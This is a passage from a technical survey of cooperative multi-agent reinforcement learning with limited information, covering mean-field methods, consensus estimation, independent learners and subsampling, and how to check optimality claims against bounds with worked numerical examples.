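The theorem is therefore weak evidence about policies that respond strongly to their surroundings. In simulations, however, the algorithm performed well on a spreading process that does not meet the theorem's conditions. In linear-quadratic problems, the gap is known to shrink exponentially as κ grows.

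### Localised training when agents move

In a ride-hailing service, the network connects places, and a driver's neighbours change as the driver moves. *Mean-Field Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies policies that use only an agent's own location and the share of agents there. At each step, an agent needs only one number about the other agents, instead of their whole distribution across locations.

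They divide the Q-function into one part for each location. Drivers move at most one link per step, but a driver arriving from a neighbouring location may have moved because of conditions one link further away. Influence can therefore travel two links per step, and the decay factor is √γ, about 0.95 for γ = 0.9.

Each location has two small neural networks. One chooses actions, and the other estimates the location's Q-values from the shares of agents and their actions within k links. To improve the policy at a location, the algorithm adds up the estimates from all locations within k links. With |S| locations and |A| actions, the best policy found in T updates has an expected optimality gap of order

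$$\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{B}}+|S|\,|A|^{1/4}\left(\gamma^{k/8}+T^{-1/4}\right).$$

The first term comes from estimating each gradient from B samples, the second from ignoring distant locations, and the third from stopping after T updates. The number of agents doesn't appear. With γ = 0.9, halving the second term takes about 53 more links, and halving the third takes 16 times as many updates. The theorem also requires the networks' width to grow at least as fast as T⁸, so even 100 updates would require on the order of 10¹⁶ neurons or more (the author's calculations).

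This gap is measured against the best policy that the networks can represent, which may be worse than the team optimum. The proof also has to rule out the false optima in the previous examples, which it does by assuming that a certain comparison between the best policy and any stationary policy is a sum with one term per location. This assumption is strong because the comparison involves ratios of probabilities, which normally multiply across locations. However, Gu and colleagues describe a network that satisfies their assumptions or mild relaxations of them.

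### Observing some groups and predicting the rest

If a team consists of several groups, its members may be able to observe some of the groups' distributions and not others. Arabneydi and Aghdam call this "partial deep-state sharing". Agents can predict the missing distributions as if those groups had infinitely many members. The unobserved agents react to the observed groups, so every agent has to update its predictions with the latest observations rather than compute them all in advance. All agents receive the same observations, so their predictions agree.

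Arabneydi and Aghdam prove that the loss from not observing some groups goes to zero as the number of agents grows, provided the unobserved groups are large. Suppose a grid has 10 batteries and 10,000 heaters, each in one of two states. Independent noise can shift the share of batteries in a state by about 0.16 in one step, but the share of heaters by only about 0.005. Broadcasting the batteries' distribution is therefore more useful, and it takes only 4 bits, compared with 14 for the heaters' (the author's own example).

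### Estimating the distribution by passing messages

Agents without a central broadcaster can estimate the distribution by repeated averaging, often called *consensus*. To estimate the share of devices that are on, each agent starts with the value 1 if its own device is on and 0 if it is off. In every round, it exchanges values with its neighbours and updates its own:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i + w\sum_{j\ \text{next to}\ i}(v_j-v_i).$$

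When an agent adds an amount to its value because of a neighbour, that neighbour subtracts the same amount from its own, so the average stays equal to the true share. If the network is connected and the weight w is small enough, all values converge to that share. With more than two states, each agent keeps one such value per state.

The speed depends on the network. With w = 1/3, reducing disagreements by a factor of 100 takes 34 rounds on a ring of 10 agents but about 3,500 on a ring of 100. Counting is faster. Agents can pass totals toward one chosen agent, which then sends the result back. This gives the exact share in 100 rounds on the larger ring, but a single broken link can cut off part of the count. (The calculations here and in the rest of this part are the author's own.)

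If the devices change state in the meantime, the agents have an old distribution. Without common noise, they can update it using the prediction formula. The remaining error comes from independent randomness since the measurement, and for a fixed delay it shrinks like 1/√N in a team of N agents.

Common noise makes delay more harmful. Suppose the weather in the household example stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9. Each household uses today's reading of its own room and a delayed distribution that reveals the earlier weather. The error rate is 10% with a delay of one day and 18% with a delay of two. From three days on, the distribution is less reliable than the household's own reading, and the error rate is back at 20%.

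An estimation error that all agents share is as harmful as a wrong initial belief, because the loss doesn't shrink as the team grows. Errors that differ between agents can be harmless because they can cancel. For example, a large team might need to split evenly between two states. If half the agents, chosen at random, overestimate the share in state 0 by 0.02 and the rest underestimate it by 0.02, the errors cancel.

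In the van example, even tiny disagreements can substantially reduce the team's reward. If one worker estimates that 49% of the team is at the first site and another estimates 51%, they go to different sites. For rules that change smoothly with the distribution, an estimation error of size e adds a loss of order e to the usual 1/√N bounds. If the rules change abruptly, all the agents must also receive a final message specifying which rule to use.

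### The choices compared

N is the number of agents, and the rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| What agents use | Message to each agent per step | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole distribution | One share per state, less one | Interchangeable agents, limited interaction | Within 1/√N of the full-sharing optimum |
| Random sample | States of k − 1 local agents and the global agent | Interaction only through the global agent | 1/√k in the published theorem, which fails if agents with different samples must agree on a plan |
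| Neighbours' states | States of all agents within κ links | Weak influence, large entropy bonus | Within 1/(κ+1)^μ of the full-sharing optimum for the modified objective |
| Own state, after training with neighbours | None | Influence that fades with distance | Stationary point, with squared gradient of order ρ^(κ+1) |
| Own location and the share there | One number | Movement along links, strong assumptions on the neural networks | Within B^(−1/2) + γ^(k/8) + T^(−1/4) of the best policy the networks can represent |
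| Distributions of some groups | One distribution per observed group | Large unobserved groups, no common noise in them | Loss from not observing the other groups goes to zero as they grow |
| Estimate from message passing | One set of shares per neighbour and round | Connected network, smooth rules | Whole-distribution bound plus a term proportional to the estimation error |
| Prediction only | None | Accurate model, known start, limited interaction, no common noise | Within 1/√N of the full-sharing optimum |

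## Learning without a coordinator

An agent can have limited information when it acts, when it learns, or both. Many of the policies described so far need little information to run, but a central learner trained them on data from the whole team. For example, the swarm robots of Cui and colleagues act on their own observations, but during training one network received the whole distribution and set the rule for all of them. Without a central learner, each agent has to improve its own policy from its own experience while its teammates do the same.

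### A moving target

An *independent learner* runs a single-agent algorithm such as Q-learning and treats its teammates as part of the environment. It doesn't see their actions, so its table needs entries only for its own actions. With 100 agents and two actions each, an agent's table has 2 entries per state, instead of the 2^100 needed to cover every joint action.

The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes that the environment's probabilities stay fixed, but they change when an agent's teammates are also learning. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, illustrate the problem with a small repeated game in which two agents each choose 1 or 2. Their shared cost is a if both choose 1, −a if both choose 2, and a + 1 if they choose differently, where a is positive.

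Let a = 1, and suppose the teammate chooses 2 with probability q. Then choosing 1 has an expected cost of 1 + q, and choosing 2 has an expected cost of 2 − 3q. If q rises from 0.1 to 0.5 as the teammate learns, the correct value for action 2 falls from 1.7 to 0.5, and action 2 becomes the better choice. An agent whose learning rate shrinks over time is slow to notice, because its estimate averages over everything the teammate used to do. (The numbers for this game are the author's own.)

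Faster reactions can instead trap the agents in a cycle. If they choose different actions and both switch to their best reply at the same moment, they swap actions, and they can keep swapping forever.

The agents can also settle on a suboptimal joint policy. Both choosing action 1 is a person-by-person optimum, meaning that neither agent gains by switching alone. Exploration doesn't necessarily help. If each agent takes a random action 10% of the time, its teammate chooses action 2 only 5% of the time, so action 2 appears to cost 1.85, compared with 1.05 for action 1. The optimality gap is 2a/(1 − β), where β is the discount factor. This gap is 20 for a = 1 and β = 0.9, and it grows without limit as a increases.

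### What independent policy gradient reaches

Gradient methods avoid the endless switching if the steps are small. The gradient of the team's value is the list of all the agents' gradients, so when all agents take a small step at the same time, the team takes one step of gradient ascent on that value.

*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves that agents using policy gradient converge in a *Markov potential game*. In such a game, when one agent alone changes its policy, a single function of the joint policy changes by exactly as much as that agent's own value. A team is the simplest case, since the shared value is such a function. If all agents observe the state and know their exact gradients, they reach an ε-Nash policy, which no agent can improve by more than ε on its own, after on the order of 1/ε² updates.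 If they estimate the gradients from sampled trajectories, they need on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates, so halving ε takes 64 times as many.

The proof relies on gradient dominance, the property that ruled out false optima in linear-quadratic problems. Here it holds only for one agent at a time, with the other agents' policies fixed. So when the joint gradient is almost zero, each agent is close to its best response, but the team may be far from its optimum.

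Later papers make the convergence faster or weaken its assumptions.

- Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, keep the order 1/ε² for exact gradients but remove the explicit dependence on the number of states. With function approximation, their method needs a number of samples of order 1/ε⁵.
- Natural policy gradient, which rescales each step, also converges to a Nash equilibrium, according to *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021). Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, show that a number of updates of order 1/ε is eventually enough if agents can evaluate policies exactly.
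- Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games*, let agents learn Q-values from observed rewards and change their policies more slowly than their estimates. The policies converge to the set of Nash equilibria with probability one.

These results all guarantee an equilibrium, but in a large team, an approximate equilibrium can earn far less than the optimum. In a version of the earlier example with 100 agents, the team earns 2 if all of them choose a, 1 if all choose b, and nothing otherwise. If every agent tosses a fair coin, no agent can raise the expected reward by even 10⁻³⁰ by changing only its own policy, because the other 99 almost never all make the same choice. Tossing coins is therefore an ε-Nash policy for practically every ε, although its expected reward is almost zero.

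The better option also loses its pull. The common starting probability above which gradient ascent leads to a rises from 1/3 for two agents to 0.48 for ten and 0.498 for 100, so the fact that a pays twice as much hardly matters. (These are the author's calculations.)

### Fixed policies for a whole phase

Yongacoglu and colleagues designed an algorithm that reaches the team optimum with high probability. Each agent observes the global state and its own actions and costs, but not the other agents' actions. The agents divide time into phases of equal length and change their policies only between phases.

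1. At the start of a phase, each agent has a deterministic *baseline policy* and a fresh Q-table. It follows the baseline policy, except for occasional random actions, and runs Q-learning until the phase ends.
2. The agent uses its table to find its best replies to what the others were doing. It also gives its baseline policy a score, the sum of that policy's estimated costs over all starting states.
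3. It compares the score with an *aspiration level*, which is the lowest score from its last W phases plus a small tolerance.
4. If the score meets the aspiration level, the agent keeps its policy if that is a best reply. Otherwise it either switches to a best reply or, with some probability, stays put. With a small probability $p_{\text{low}}$, it ignores all this and draws a policy at random.
5. If the score misses the aspiration level, the agent changes its policy by a rule that the designer can choose, and it draws a random policy with a larger probability $p_{\text{high}}$.

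No agent changes policy during a phase, so each faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and Q-learning gives reliable values if the phase is long enough. In step 4, each agent has some chance of keeping its current policy, which breaks the cycle of simultaneous switching. In the example above, if each agent keeps its policy half of the time, exactly one of them switches with probability 1/2, and the two then agree.

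Agents can use their scores to judge whether the joint policy is optimal, which none of them can observe directly. Because the agents share the same cost function, an optimal joint policy gives every agent its lowest possible score, and any other joint policy gives a higher one. If the estimates are accurate and the agents remember a phase in which the joint policy was optimal, all of them are satisfied when the current joint policy is optimal and dissatisfied when it isn't. Agents look back only W phases because their estimates are noisy. Without this limit, a score that was too low by chance would remain the standard, and no policy could meet it.

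### Why the process concentrates on optimal policies

Suppose first that the agents' judgements are always correct. With N agents that have M deterministic policies each, the team leaves the optimal set only if a satisfied agent experiments, which has a probability of at most $Np_{\text{low}}$ per phase. It enters the set with a probability of at least $(p_{\text{high}}/M)^N$, the chance that all agents draw at random and happen to pick a given optimal policy. Over a long run, entries and exits must balance, so the share of phases with an optimal policy is at least

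$$1-\frac{N p_{\text{low}}}{N p_{\text{low}}+(p_{\text{high}}/M)^N}.$$

This approaches 1 as $p_{\text{low}}$ goes to zero. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that the real algorithm behaves almost like this idealised one if the phases and the memory W are long enough. For any ε, suitable settings make the long-run probability of an optimal joint policy at least 1 − ε. The policies never settle completely, because satisfied agents keep experimenting.

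In a variant of the algorithm, the joint policy converges to an optimal one with probability one if the phases are suitably long and every agent knows in advance a cost level above that of the optimal joint policies and below that of all others. Each agent uses this level as a fixed aspiration level and gradually stops experimenting when satisfied.

In a simulation with two agents, two states and two actions, the agents had to match both each other and the state. One joint policy was optimal, and three others were suboptimal equilibria. In one version, each phase lasted 5,000 steps, agents remembered 50 phases, and dissatisfied agents always drew a random policy. That version is simple enough that the author could calculate exactly what perfect judgement would achieve, and has added the result to the table.

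| Experimentation when satisfied, $p_{\text{low}}$ | Time at the optimum with perfect judgement | Time at the optimum in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 46% | 43% |
| 0.01 | 81% | 78% |
| 0.005 | 89% | 86% |
| 0.001 | 98% | 95% |

Forgetting probably explains part of the difference. After leaving the optimum, the agents have a 4% chance of searching for 50 phases without finding it again. By then they no longer remember how low the cost can be and may accept a worse policy.

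### The price in time

Random search is quick for two agents with four policies each, which find the optimal pair after 16 phases on average, or 80,000 time steps. Ten such agents need about a million phases on average, or five billion steps. To then spend 95% of the time at the optimum, satisfied agents would have to experiment with a probability below 7 in a billion. The calculations in this part are the author's own. Letting dissatisfied agents move to best replies can speed up the search, but it can also lead them to a suboptimal equilibrium first.

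The number of policies per agent grows even faster. An agent with two actions has $2^{|X|}$ deterministic policies, where $|X|$ is the number of global states. If the global state is the joint state of ten on-off devices, there are 1,024 states and each agent has $2^{1024}$ policies.

The theorem's settings are also far from practical. For $p_{\text{low}}$ = 0.001, the formula in the proof requires agents to remember more than 380 million phases to be at the optimum 90% of the time. In the simulation, agents that remembered 50 phases were at the optimum more than 90% of the time. The result shows that independent learners can reach a team optimum without seeing one another's actions, but it doesn't provide a method for large teams.

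### When agents see only their own states

The 2019 paper left this case to future research. *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2022) studies it for agents that affect one another through the population distribution. Each agent may have its own cost, but the model includes teams whose shared cost depends only on the distribution, as in the splitting example.

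What an agent can learn depends on what it observes. If the other agents follow fixed policies, the agent faces a single-agent problem with a partly hidden state. If it sees the distribution and the others all use the same policy, nothing relevant is hidden. Yongacoglu and colleagues show with counterexamples that both conditions matter.

When part of the state is hidden, Q-learning estimates still converge with probability one under mild conditions if all policies are fixed. This holds for every observation pattern in the paper, including no sharing. But the estimates converge to the values of a simplified problem in which the agent's observation is the complete state. Yongacoglu and colleagues call these values *subjective*, and call a joint policy a *subjective equilibrium* if every agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own subjective values.

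Such an equilibrium can be worse than a person-by-person optimum, as the splitting example with no sharing shows (the author's own calculation). If both agents switch states at every step, apart from very rare random actions, then over a long run they are together half of the time, whichever state an agent is in. Every entry in an agent's table therefore converges to 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5, and no policy seems better than the current one. But agents that start together stay together for a long time, at a total cost close to 5. If one of them stayed in state 0, it would meet the other only every second step, and the cost would fall to about 2.6.

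Even this weaker kind of equilibrium has been proven to exist in general only when agents observe the global state or the distribution. Yongacoglu and colleagues also give an independent learning algorithm that leads agents to a subjective equilibrium in those two cases. If agents see only a compressed version of the distribution, the algorithm's guarantee requires an additional assumption about the equilibria.

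*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) studies teams in which each agent updates its own limited memory and acts on that memory and its current observation. It, too, distinguishes globally optimal policies from those that are only person-by-person optimal.

### Learning the same model separately

Agents can also learn a model of the costs and transitions instead of a policy. Bayraktar and Kara compare two ways to learn a linear model. In the coordinated version, a central learner sees the states, actions and costs of all agents. With infinitely many agents, it can determine the exact transition probabilities for every state and action in use at the current distribution from a single time step. If the true model is linear in d features, the learner can recover it exactly from d sufficiently different distributions.

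In the independent version described earlier, agents use only their own data and the observed distribution. After each step, an agent adjusts its model slightly to reduce the prediction error. Bayraktar and Kara prove that the model converges with probability one to the least-squares fit for the distributions the agent has experienced, so local data can replace the central dataset.

As noted earlier, an infinite population that explores independently may see only one distribution. Suppose the agents choose their next state freely and the true cost is s, the share of the population in state 0. The features are a constant and s. If infinitely many agents explore by tossing fair coins, s is 0.5 at every step and the cost is always 0.5. Starting from zero, the learning rule converges to the model 0.4 + 0.2s. It fits the data perfectly, but it predicts a cost of 0.4 when state 0 is empty, where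 the true cost is 0. (The numbers in this example are the author's own.)

A shared random signal solves the problem. If all agents choose state 0 with probability 0.2 after some signals and 0.8 after others, they see two different shares of the population in that state and recover the correct cost. The signal can be a common random seed, so the agents needn't exchange any data. Bayraktar and Kara's convergence proof requires that the signals keep moving agents between states, so that the population's starting distribution eventually stops mattering. It is enough to have an action that sends any agent to one particular state, provided the signals sometimes make everyone use it.

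In a finite team, individual coin tosses also make the share s vary, but only slightly if the team is large. The amount of data an agent needs to learn how transition probabilities change with s is inversely proportional to the variance of s. With fair coins, an agent needs 36 times as much data as with the shared signal above in a team of 100, and 3,600 times as much in a team of 10,000.

### Good models, different policies

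Even perfect models don't make the agents choose the same policy. In Bayraktar and Kara's earlier example with two optimal policies, everyone should toss coins or everyone should go to state 0. If a fraction f of the population tosses coins and the rest go to state 0, the cost of each later step is

$$\tfrac12\min(f,\,1-f).$$

A 90-10 split between the two policies gives a loss of 0.05 per step. An even split gives the largest possible loss, 0.25 per step, which produces the earlier total of 2.25 when the discount factor is 0.9.

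If the agents have identical models, they can avoid this by breaking ties in a fixed order. Separate learning makes that harder (the argument is the author's own). Each agent's estimates contain small errors, so one agent may estimate that coin tossing is better by 0.001 while another estimates that it is worse by 0.001, which leaves no exact tie for the rule to break. If the errors favour each policy equally often, half of the population chooses each one. The total cost is then 2.25 however small the errors are, so more training doesn't help unless it removes them completely.

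The agents can instead agree to go down a common list of policies and take the first whose estimated cost is within, say, 0.01 of the best. This works if their estimation errors are much smaller than 0.01 and no policy's true cost is close to the edge of that range. Otherwise, somebody has to announce the choice.

### Taking turns with a sample of the population

A team can also avoid the moving target by letting only one of its parts learn at a time. Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, do this for one global agent and n identical local agents, like the van and its workers. When the team runs, the global agent sees its own state and those of k randomly chosen local agents. A local agent sees only its own state and the global agent's. Unlike in the earlier sampling method, the workers don't draw their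 own samples, so their plans can't conflict.

Training alternates between two problems:

1. Fix the local agents' common rule. The global agent learns a near-best reply by Q-learning in a simulated system with only k local agents.
2. Fix the global agent's policy. The local agents' common rule is now the only thing left to improve, and a standard single-agent algorithm searches for a near-best reply.
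3. Accept a new policy only if it raises the estimated team value by more than a set tolerance. Stop when a proposed change is too small to count.

In the second problem, the global agent reacts to k local agents, so a single worker can't predict the global agent's moves from what it sees. Anand and Karmarkar therefore simulate k workers that act one after another within each time step, all using the same rule.

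Every accepted change raises the shared value, which has an upper limit, so the process must stop. By the theorem, with high probability it stops at an approximate Nash equilibrium whose error is of order 1/√k, up to logarithmic factors.

The guarantee can't be stronger, because each side improves only its own policy. Suppose a worker earns 1 when it and the van are both at site A, and 2 when both are at site B. If the van always goes to A, the workers do best to go there too, and then the van has no reason to leave. With a discount factor of 0.9, the team earns a total of 10 instead of 20. Sampling more workers doesn't help, since this is an exact equilibrium even when the van sees all of them. Anand and Karmarkar accept such outcomes because the full-sharing optimum may need a policy that depends on everyone's state, which agents with limited information can't carry out. But the method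 can miss the better policy in this example even though that policy needs no additional information.

The constants are large as well. With two states per local agent, two actions for the global agent, a maximum reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound for k = 100 is about 259, although no policy can earn more than 10 in total. It drops below 10 only when k exceeds about 78,000. The published algorithm also uses this number as its tolerance for accepting changes, so with k = 100 it would stop immediately and return its initial random policies. Anyone who uses it has to set a smaller tolerance. (All figures for this method are the author's calculations.)

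The training is also less decentralised than the policies, because both learners draw transitions from a simulator and the procedure determines whose turn it is and compares the results.

### Independent learners and central critics in practice

Most practical work uses neural networks and one of two set-ups, represented earlier by IPPO and MAPPO. They differ in the *critic*, a network that estimates long-run reward. In IPPO, each agent trains its own critic from local observations, while in MAPPO the critic uses the global state. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) explains that the critic is used only to judge actions during training, so the agents don't need it afterwards. MAPPO's approach is usually called centralised training with decentralised execution.

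IPPO is easier to scale. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), a study of carbon prices and power generation, notes that IPPO's memory use grows only in proportion to the number of agents and that no single network gets larger. A central critic that receives every agent's observations has to grow with the team. However, the study notes that IPPO isn't guaranteed to avoid *credit assignment* problems, in which an agent can't tell how much its own action contributed to the shared reward.

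Those problems get worse in large teams. Suppose the team's reward is the average of N individual rewards, each with random variation of about 1, and a better action raises an agent's own reward by 1. The average then rises by 1/N, while random variation shifts it by about 1/√N. The agent needs about N samples to reduce the noise in its estimate to the size of the effect, or about 10,000 samples in a team of 10,000 (the author's estimate). A critic that sees the other agents' states can account for part of this variation. In one board game, *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) found that MAPPO learned faster than independent learners and kept earning higher rewards.

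Neither method is guaranteed in general to reach the team optimum. A central critic evaluates the team's current behaviour more accurately, but if both agents in this section's first example choose 1, even a perfect critic will assign a lower value to either agent switching alone.

*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) measures how much decentralisation reduces performance. Each agent inspects and repairs one of four deteriorating components, and the problem is small enough for a central planning algorithm to find a nearly optimal policy. If the system needs all four components, the decentralised methods perform 0.3% worse than this policy on average. If one working component is enough, they perform 10.3% worse on average, and the best of them 6.3% worse. They still consistently beat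 optimised rules of thumb.

If the system needs every component, each agent should repair its own regardless of what the others do, but if one working component is enough, the agents have to agree on who repairs. Learning can go wrong in the second case, as in a two-component example where a repair costs 1 and a system failure costs 5 (the numbers are the author's own). Some popular methods approximate the team's value by a sum with one term per agent. If one working component is enough and the training data cover all combinations equally, the team's average cost is 1.5 when a given agent repairs and 3 when it does not. Both agents therefore learn to repair, and the team pays 2 when a single repair would have cost 1. If the system needs both components, the same approximation also leads both agents to repair, which is optimal in that case.

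Other researchers have tested such methods on systems with up to 100 components, but Bhustali and colleagues point out that these tests compared the results only with rules of thumb. The tests show that training is feasible at that size, but they don't measure how close the results come to the optimum.

Communication between neighbours can make decentralised training faster. In *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (Benjamin and Abate, 2025), agents learn during a single continuous run, without a simulator that can restart the population. Each agent estimates the population's distribution and the team's average reward from its neighbours' messages. To estimate the reward, agents pass on lists of names and rewards for several rounds, then each averages the values it has received. Each agent also computes its own policy update and sends it to its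 neighbours, and updates that perform well spread through the team.

In the experiments, networked teams improved faster than both independent learners and teams with one central learner. A networked team tries many updates in parallel and keeps the better ones, while a central learner produces one at a time. In one class of games, a smaller communication radius even helped. Benjamin and Abate also prove the speed advantage for several classes of cooperative games, but faster improvement doesn't guarantee that a team reaches its optimum.

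## Checking a claim that learning reaches the optimum

A claim that learning reaches "the optimum" may refer to the best policy on a grid, the best common rule or the best policy of any kind. Anyone judging the claim should first write down the number of agents, what each one knows when it acts, which policies the team may use and which optimum serves as the benchmark. They should then split the optimality gap into parts, put numbers into the theorem, and finally test the learned policy under conditions it wasn't trained for.

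### Splitting the gap

The safest benchmark is the full-sharing optimum with individual rules, for the same number of agents. A benchmark for another team size can mislead. In the earlier linear-quadratic example, two agents that observe the average can reduce their cost to 0.81 per step, while the infinite-population optimum is 1.62, so even a badly trained pair could seem to beat the optimum if compared with the infinite-population figure.

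Let $J_n(\pi)$ be the cost of policy π in a team of n agents, and define:

- $J_n^{\text{full}}$: the full-sharing optimum with individual rules.
- $J_n^{\text{info}}$: the optimum with individual rules when agents have only the information they will really have.
- $J_n^{\text{class}}$: the optimum when, in addition, the team may use only the allowed policies, such as common rules.
- $\pi_\infty$: the best allowed policy for an infinite population.
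- $\pi_h$: the policy that perfect training would find with the chosen grid or features.
- $\hat\pi$: the policy that training actually found.

The gap $J_n(\hat\pi)-J_n^{\text{full}}$ is then exactly the sum of five differences.

| Part of the gap | Difference | Does more training reduce it? | Do more agents reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | $J_n^{\text{info}}-J_n^{\text{full}}$ | No | Often, if agents are interchangeable and there is no common noise |
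| Restricted policies | $J_n^{\text{class}}-J_n^{\text{info}}$ | No | Yes for common randomised rules under the usual conditions; not in general for deterministic rules |
| Finite population | $J_n(\pi_\infty)-J_n^{\text{class}}$ | No | Yes, typically like 1/√n |
| Approximation | $J_n(\pi_h)-J_n(\pi_\infty)$ | No | No |
| Unfinished learning | $J_n(\hat\pi)-J_n(\pi_h)$ | Yes, unless the method stops at a false optimum | No, and it may grow |

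The sizes of the first two parts depend on the order in which we impose the restrictions, so a breakdown should include that order. In the two-agent splitting example, agents that share no information and follow a common rule lose 2.25. If we first remove the information and then require a common rule, the common rule accounts for the whole loss. In the opposite order, the common rule accounts for only 0.41 and the missing information for 1.84.

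Bayraktar and colleagues also bound the error from each approximation separately. They divide each agent's continuous state space into cells, then let the number of agents go to infinity, and finally put a grid on the distributions. A grid can cause more than one kind of error. *Robust Q-learning for mean-field control under Wasserstein uncertainty in common noise* (2026) distinguishes the error caused by moving a distribution and a rule to the nearest grid points from the error in the values at those points.

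### Which limit comes first

A theorem may let training go on forever for each fixed team size and only then let the team grow. Another may start with an infinite population and then let training go on forever. The results can differ, as a variation of the earlier model-learning example shows. (All figures in this part are the author's own calculations.)

Each agent freely chooses its next state. Its cost at each step is s, the share of agents in state 0, plus 0.5 if it chooses state 1. The agents know about the added 0.5 but have to learn how the rest of the cost depends on s. With a discount factor of 0.9, everyone should choose state 1, because this adds 0.5 to the current cost but avoids a cost worth 0.9 at the next step.

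As before, an infinite population that explores by tossing fair coins learns the model 0.4 + 0.2s. According to this model, avoiding state 0 is worth only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so everyone chooses state 0, and the team loses 4 in total compared with the optimum. In a finite team, s fluctuates a little, so the agents eventually learn the true cost. If G(T, n) is the gap after T updates with n agents, then

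$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\lim_{T\to\infty}G(T,n)=0, \qquad \lim_{T\to\infty}\lim_{n\to\infty}G(T,n)=4.$$

In practice, the number of updates T and the number of agents n are both finite, so the result depends on which grows faster. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, a team of 100 needs about 2,900 updates to find the right policy, and a team of 10,000 needs about 290,000. If every team gets 10,000 updates, only teams of up to about 340 agents find it. An experimenter who increased n without training longer would conclude that the method gets worse in large teams, although it converges for every n. A useful theorem therefore bounds the gap to the optimum in terms of both T and n.

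The length of a run matters in the same way. In the earlier linear example, prediction errors grow by a factor of 1.08 per step. A large enough team keeps these errors small for a run of any given length, but they eventually become too large if the run continues with the same number of agents.

### Refining the grid as the team grows

To keep the 1/√n rate, the largest distance to a grid point must shrink at least as fast as 1/√n. Making the grid much finer than that helps little, because the population error then dominates.

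Bayraktar and colleagues analyse a convenient grid made up of the distributions that a smaller team could form. For 10,000 agents with four states each, using the distributions of a 100-agent team gives steps of 0.01, which matches 1/√n. This grid has 176,851 points, compared with about 1.7 × 10¹¹ possible distributions for the full team.

The rules need a grid too if they randomise. Carmona and Laurière give the size of the combined table for k states and m actions per agent. If both grids shrink like 1/√n, it grows like

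$$n^{\frac{(k-1)+k(m-1)}{2}}.$$

With four states and two actions, the exponent is 3.5, so 100 times as many agents require 10 million times as many table entries. If the learner cycles through the table, the number of updates shown to be sufficient rises by a factor of at least 10³⁰ (the author's calculation). So a proof that the error vanishes "as the grid is refined" can be correct even if nobody could carry out the training.

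### From a rate to a number

A rate such as 1/√k leaves out the constants, so the next step is to put realistic numbers into the full bound. Testing a printed formula on a small case first can catch mistakes. For example, Bayraktar and colleagues give the number of possible distributions of N agents over M cells as (M+N−1)!/((N−1)! M!), which swaps M and N. With 100 agents and two cells, their formula gives 5,050, but the right answer is 101, because the first cell can hold any number of agents from 0 to 100.

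The sampling method of Anand and colleagues is a good example of what constants can do. In the latest version of the paper, which was a NeurIPS 2025 spotlight, the bound on the lost reward is

$$\frac{R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{n-k+1}{2nk}\,\ln\frac{40R\,|S_l||A_l||A_g|\,k^{|A_l|+1/2}}{(1-\gamma)^2}}+\frac{4}{\sqrt k}.$$

Here $|S_l|$ and $|A_l|$ are the numbers of states and actions of a local agent, and $|A_g|$ is the number of actions of the global agent. Take rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and two elements in every set. For 1,000 agents and samples of 100, the logarithm is 21.9 and the bound is

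$$100\sqrt{\frac{901}{200{,}000}\times 21.9}+0.4\approx 31.8.$$

Every policy earns between 0 and 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total, so the gap can't exceed 10 whatever the agents do. The table also shows how many simulated samples the theorem requires for each update of one table entry (the author's calculations).

| Agents sampled, out of 1,000 | Bound on the gap | Samples per update |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31.8 | 4 × 10²² |
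| 577 | 9.99 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1 × 10³⁰ |

The bound first drops below 10 at 577 sampled agents. In an extremely large team, getting below 10 would take about 1,460 sampled agents, and getting below 1 would take about 210,000. Even when the sample is the whole team, 0.37 of the bound comes from the sampling term, because the proof's formula has n − k + 1 where one would expect n − k.

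The factor 1/(1 − γ)² is the main reason the bound is so large. With a discount factor of 0.5, the bound for samples of 100 is 1.56, and the largest possible gap is 2. Anand and colleagues note that their bound's dependence on the discount factor may be loose. The later paper *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* has the same factor in its bound. For samples of 100 with the first set of numbers and a smoothness constant of 1, that bound is at least 59 before adding the error from a finite number of training samples.

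A bound of 31.8 covers the worst problem that fits the assumptions, and most problems are easier, so it isn't evidence that the method performs badly. The bound is still useful to a designer if the theorem's assumptions hold and its proof is right (the van example showed that this proof fails when agents with separate samples must agree on a plan). For example, a sample four times as large roughly halves the bound if the team is much larger than the sample. But the designer can't use the bound to find a sample size that is large enough for a particular application.

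Checking the claim also involves checking its assumptions numerically. Bayraktar and Kara test their methods on a fleet of taxis that choose whether to relocate between areas of high and low demand. Their bounds require βK < 1, as explained earlier, and K = 1.3 for the taxis (calculated for this report). The experiment uses a discount factor β of 0.7, so βK = 0.91 and the condition holds. It would fail at discount factors of about 0.77 or higher.

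### Tests to run

A linear-quadratic team is a good first test because the Riccati equations give its exact optimum. It helps to compare both the learned gains and the costs with their optimal values, because wrong gains may barely change the cost. In the ten-user grid, ignoring the average entirely raised the cost by only 2.2%. Passing this test isn't enough, because agents in such a team never need to separate. The two-agent splitting example tests whether they can. Its total cost is 0.5 with individual rules, 0.909 with a common randomised rule and 5 with a common deterministic rule, so the cost shows which kind the method has found.

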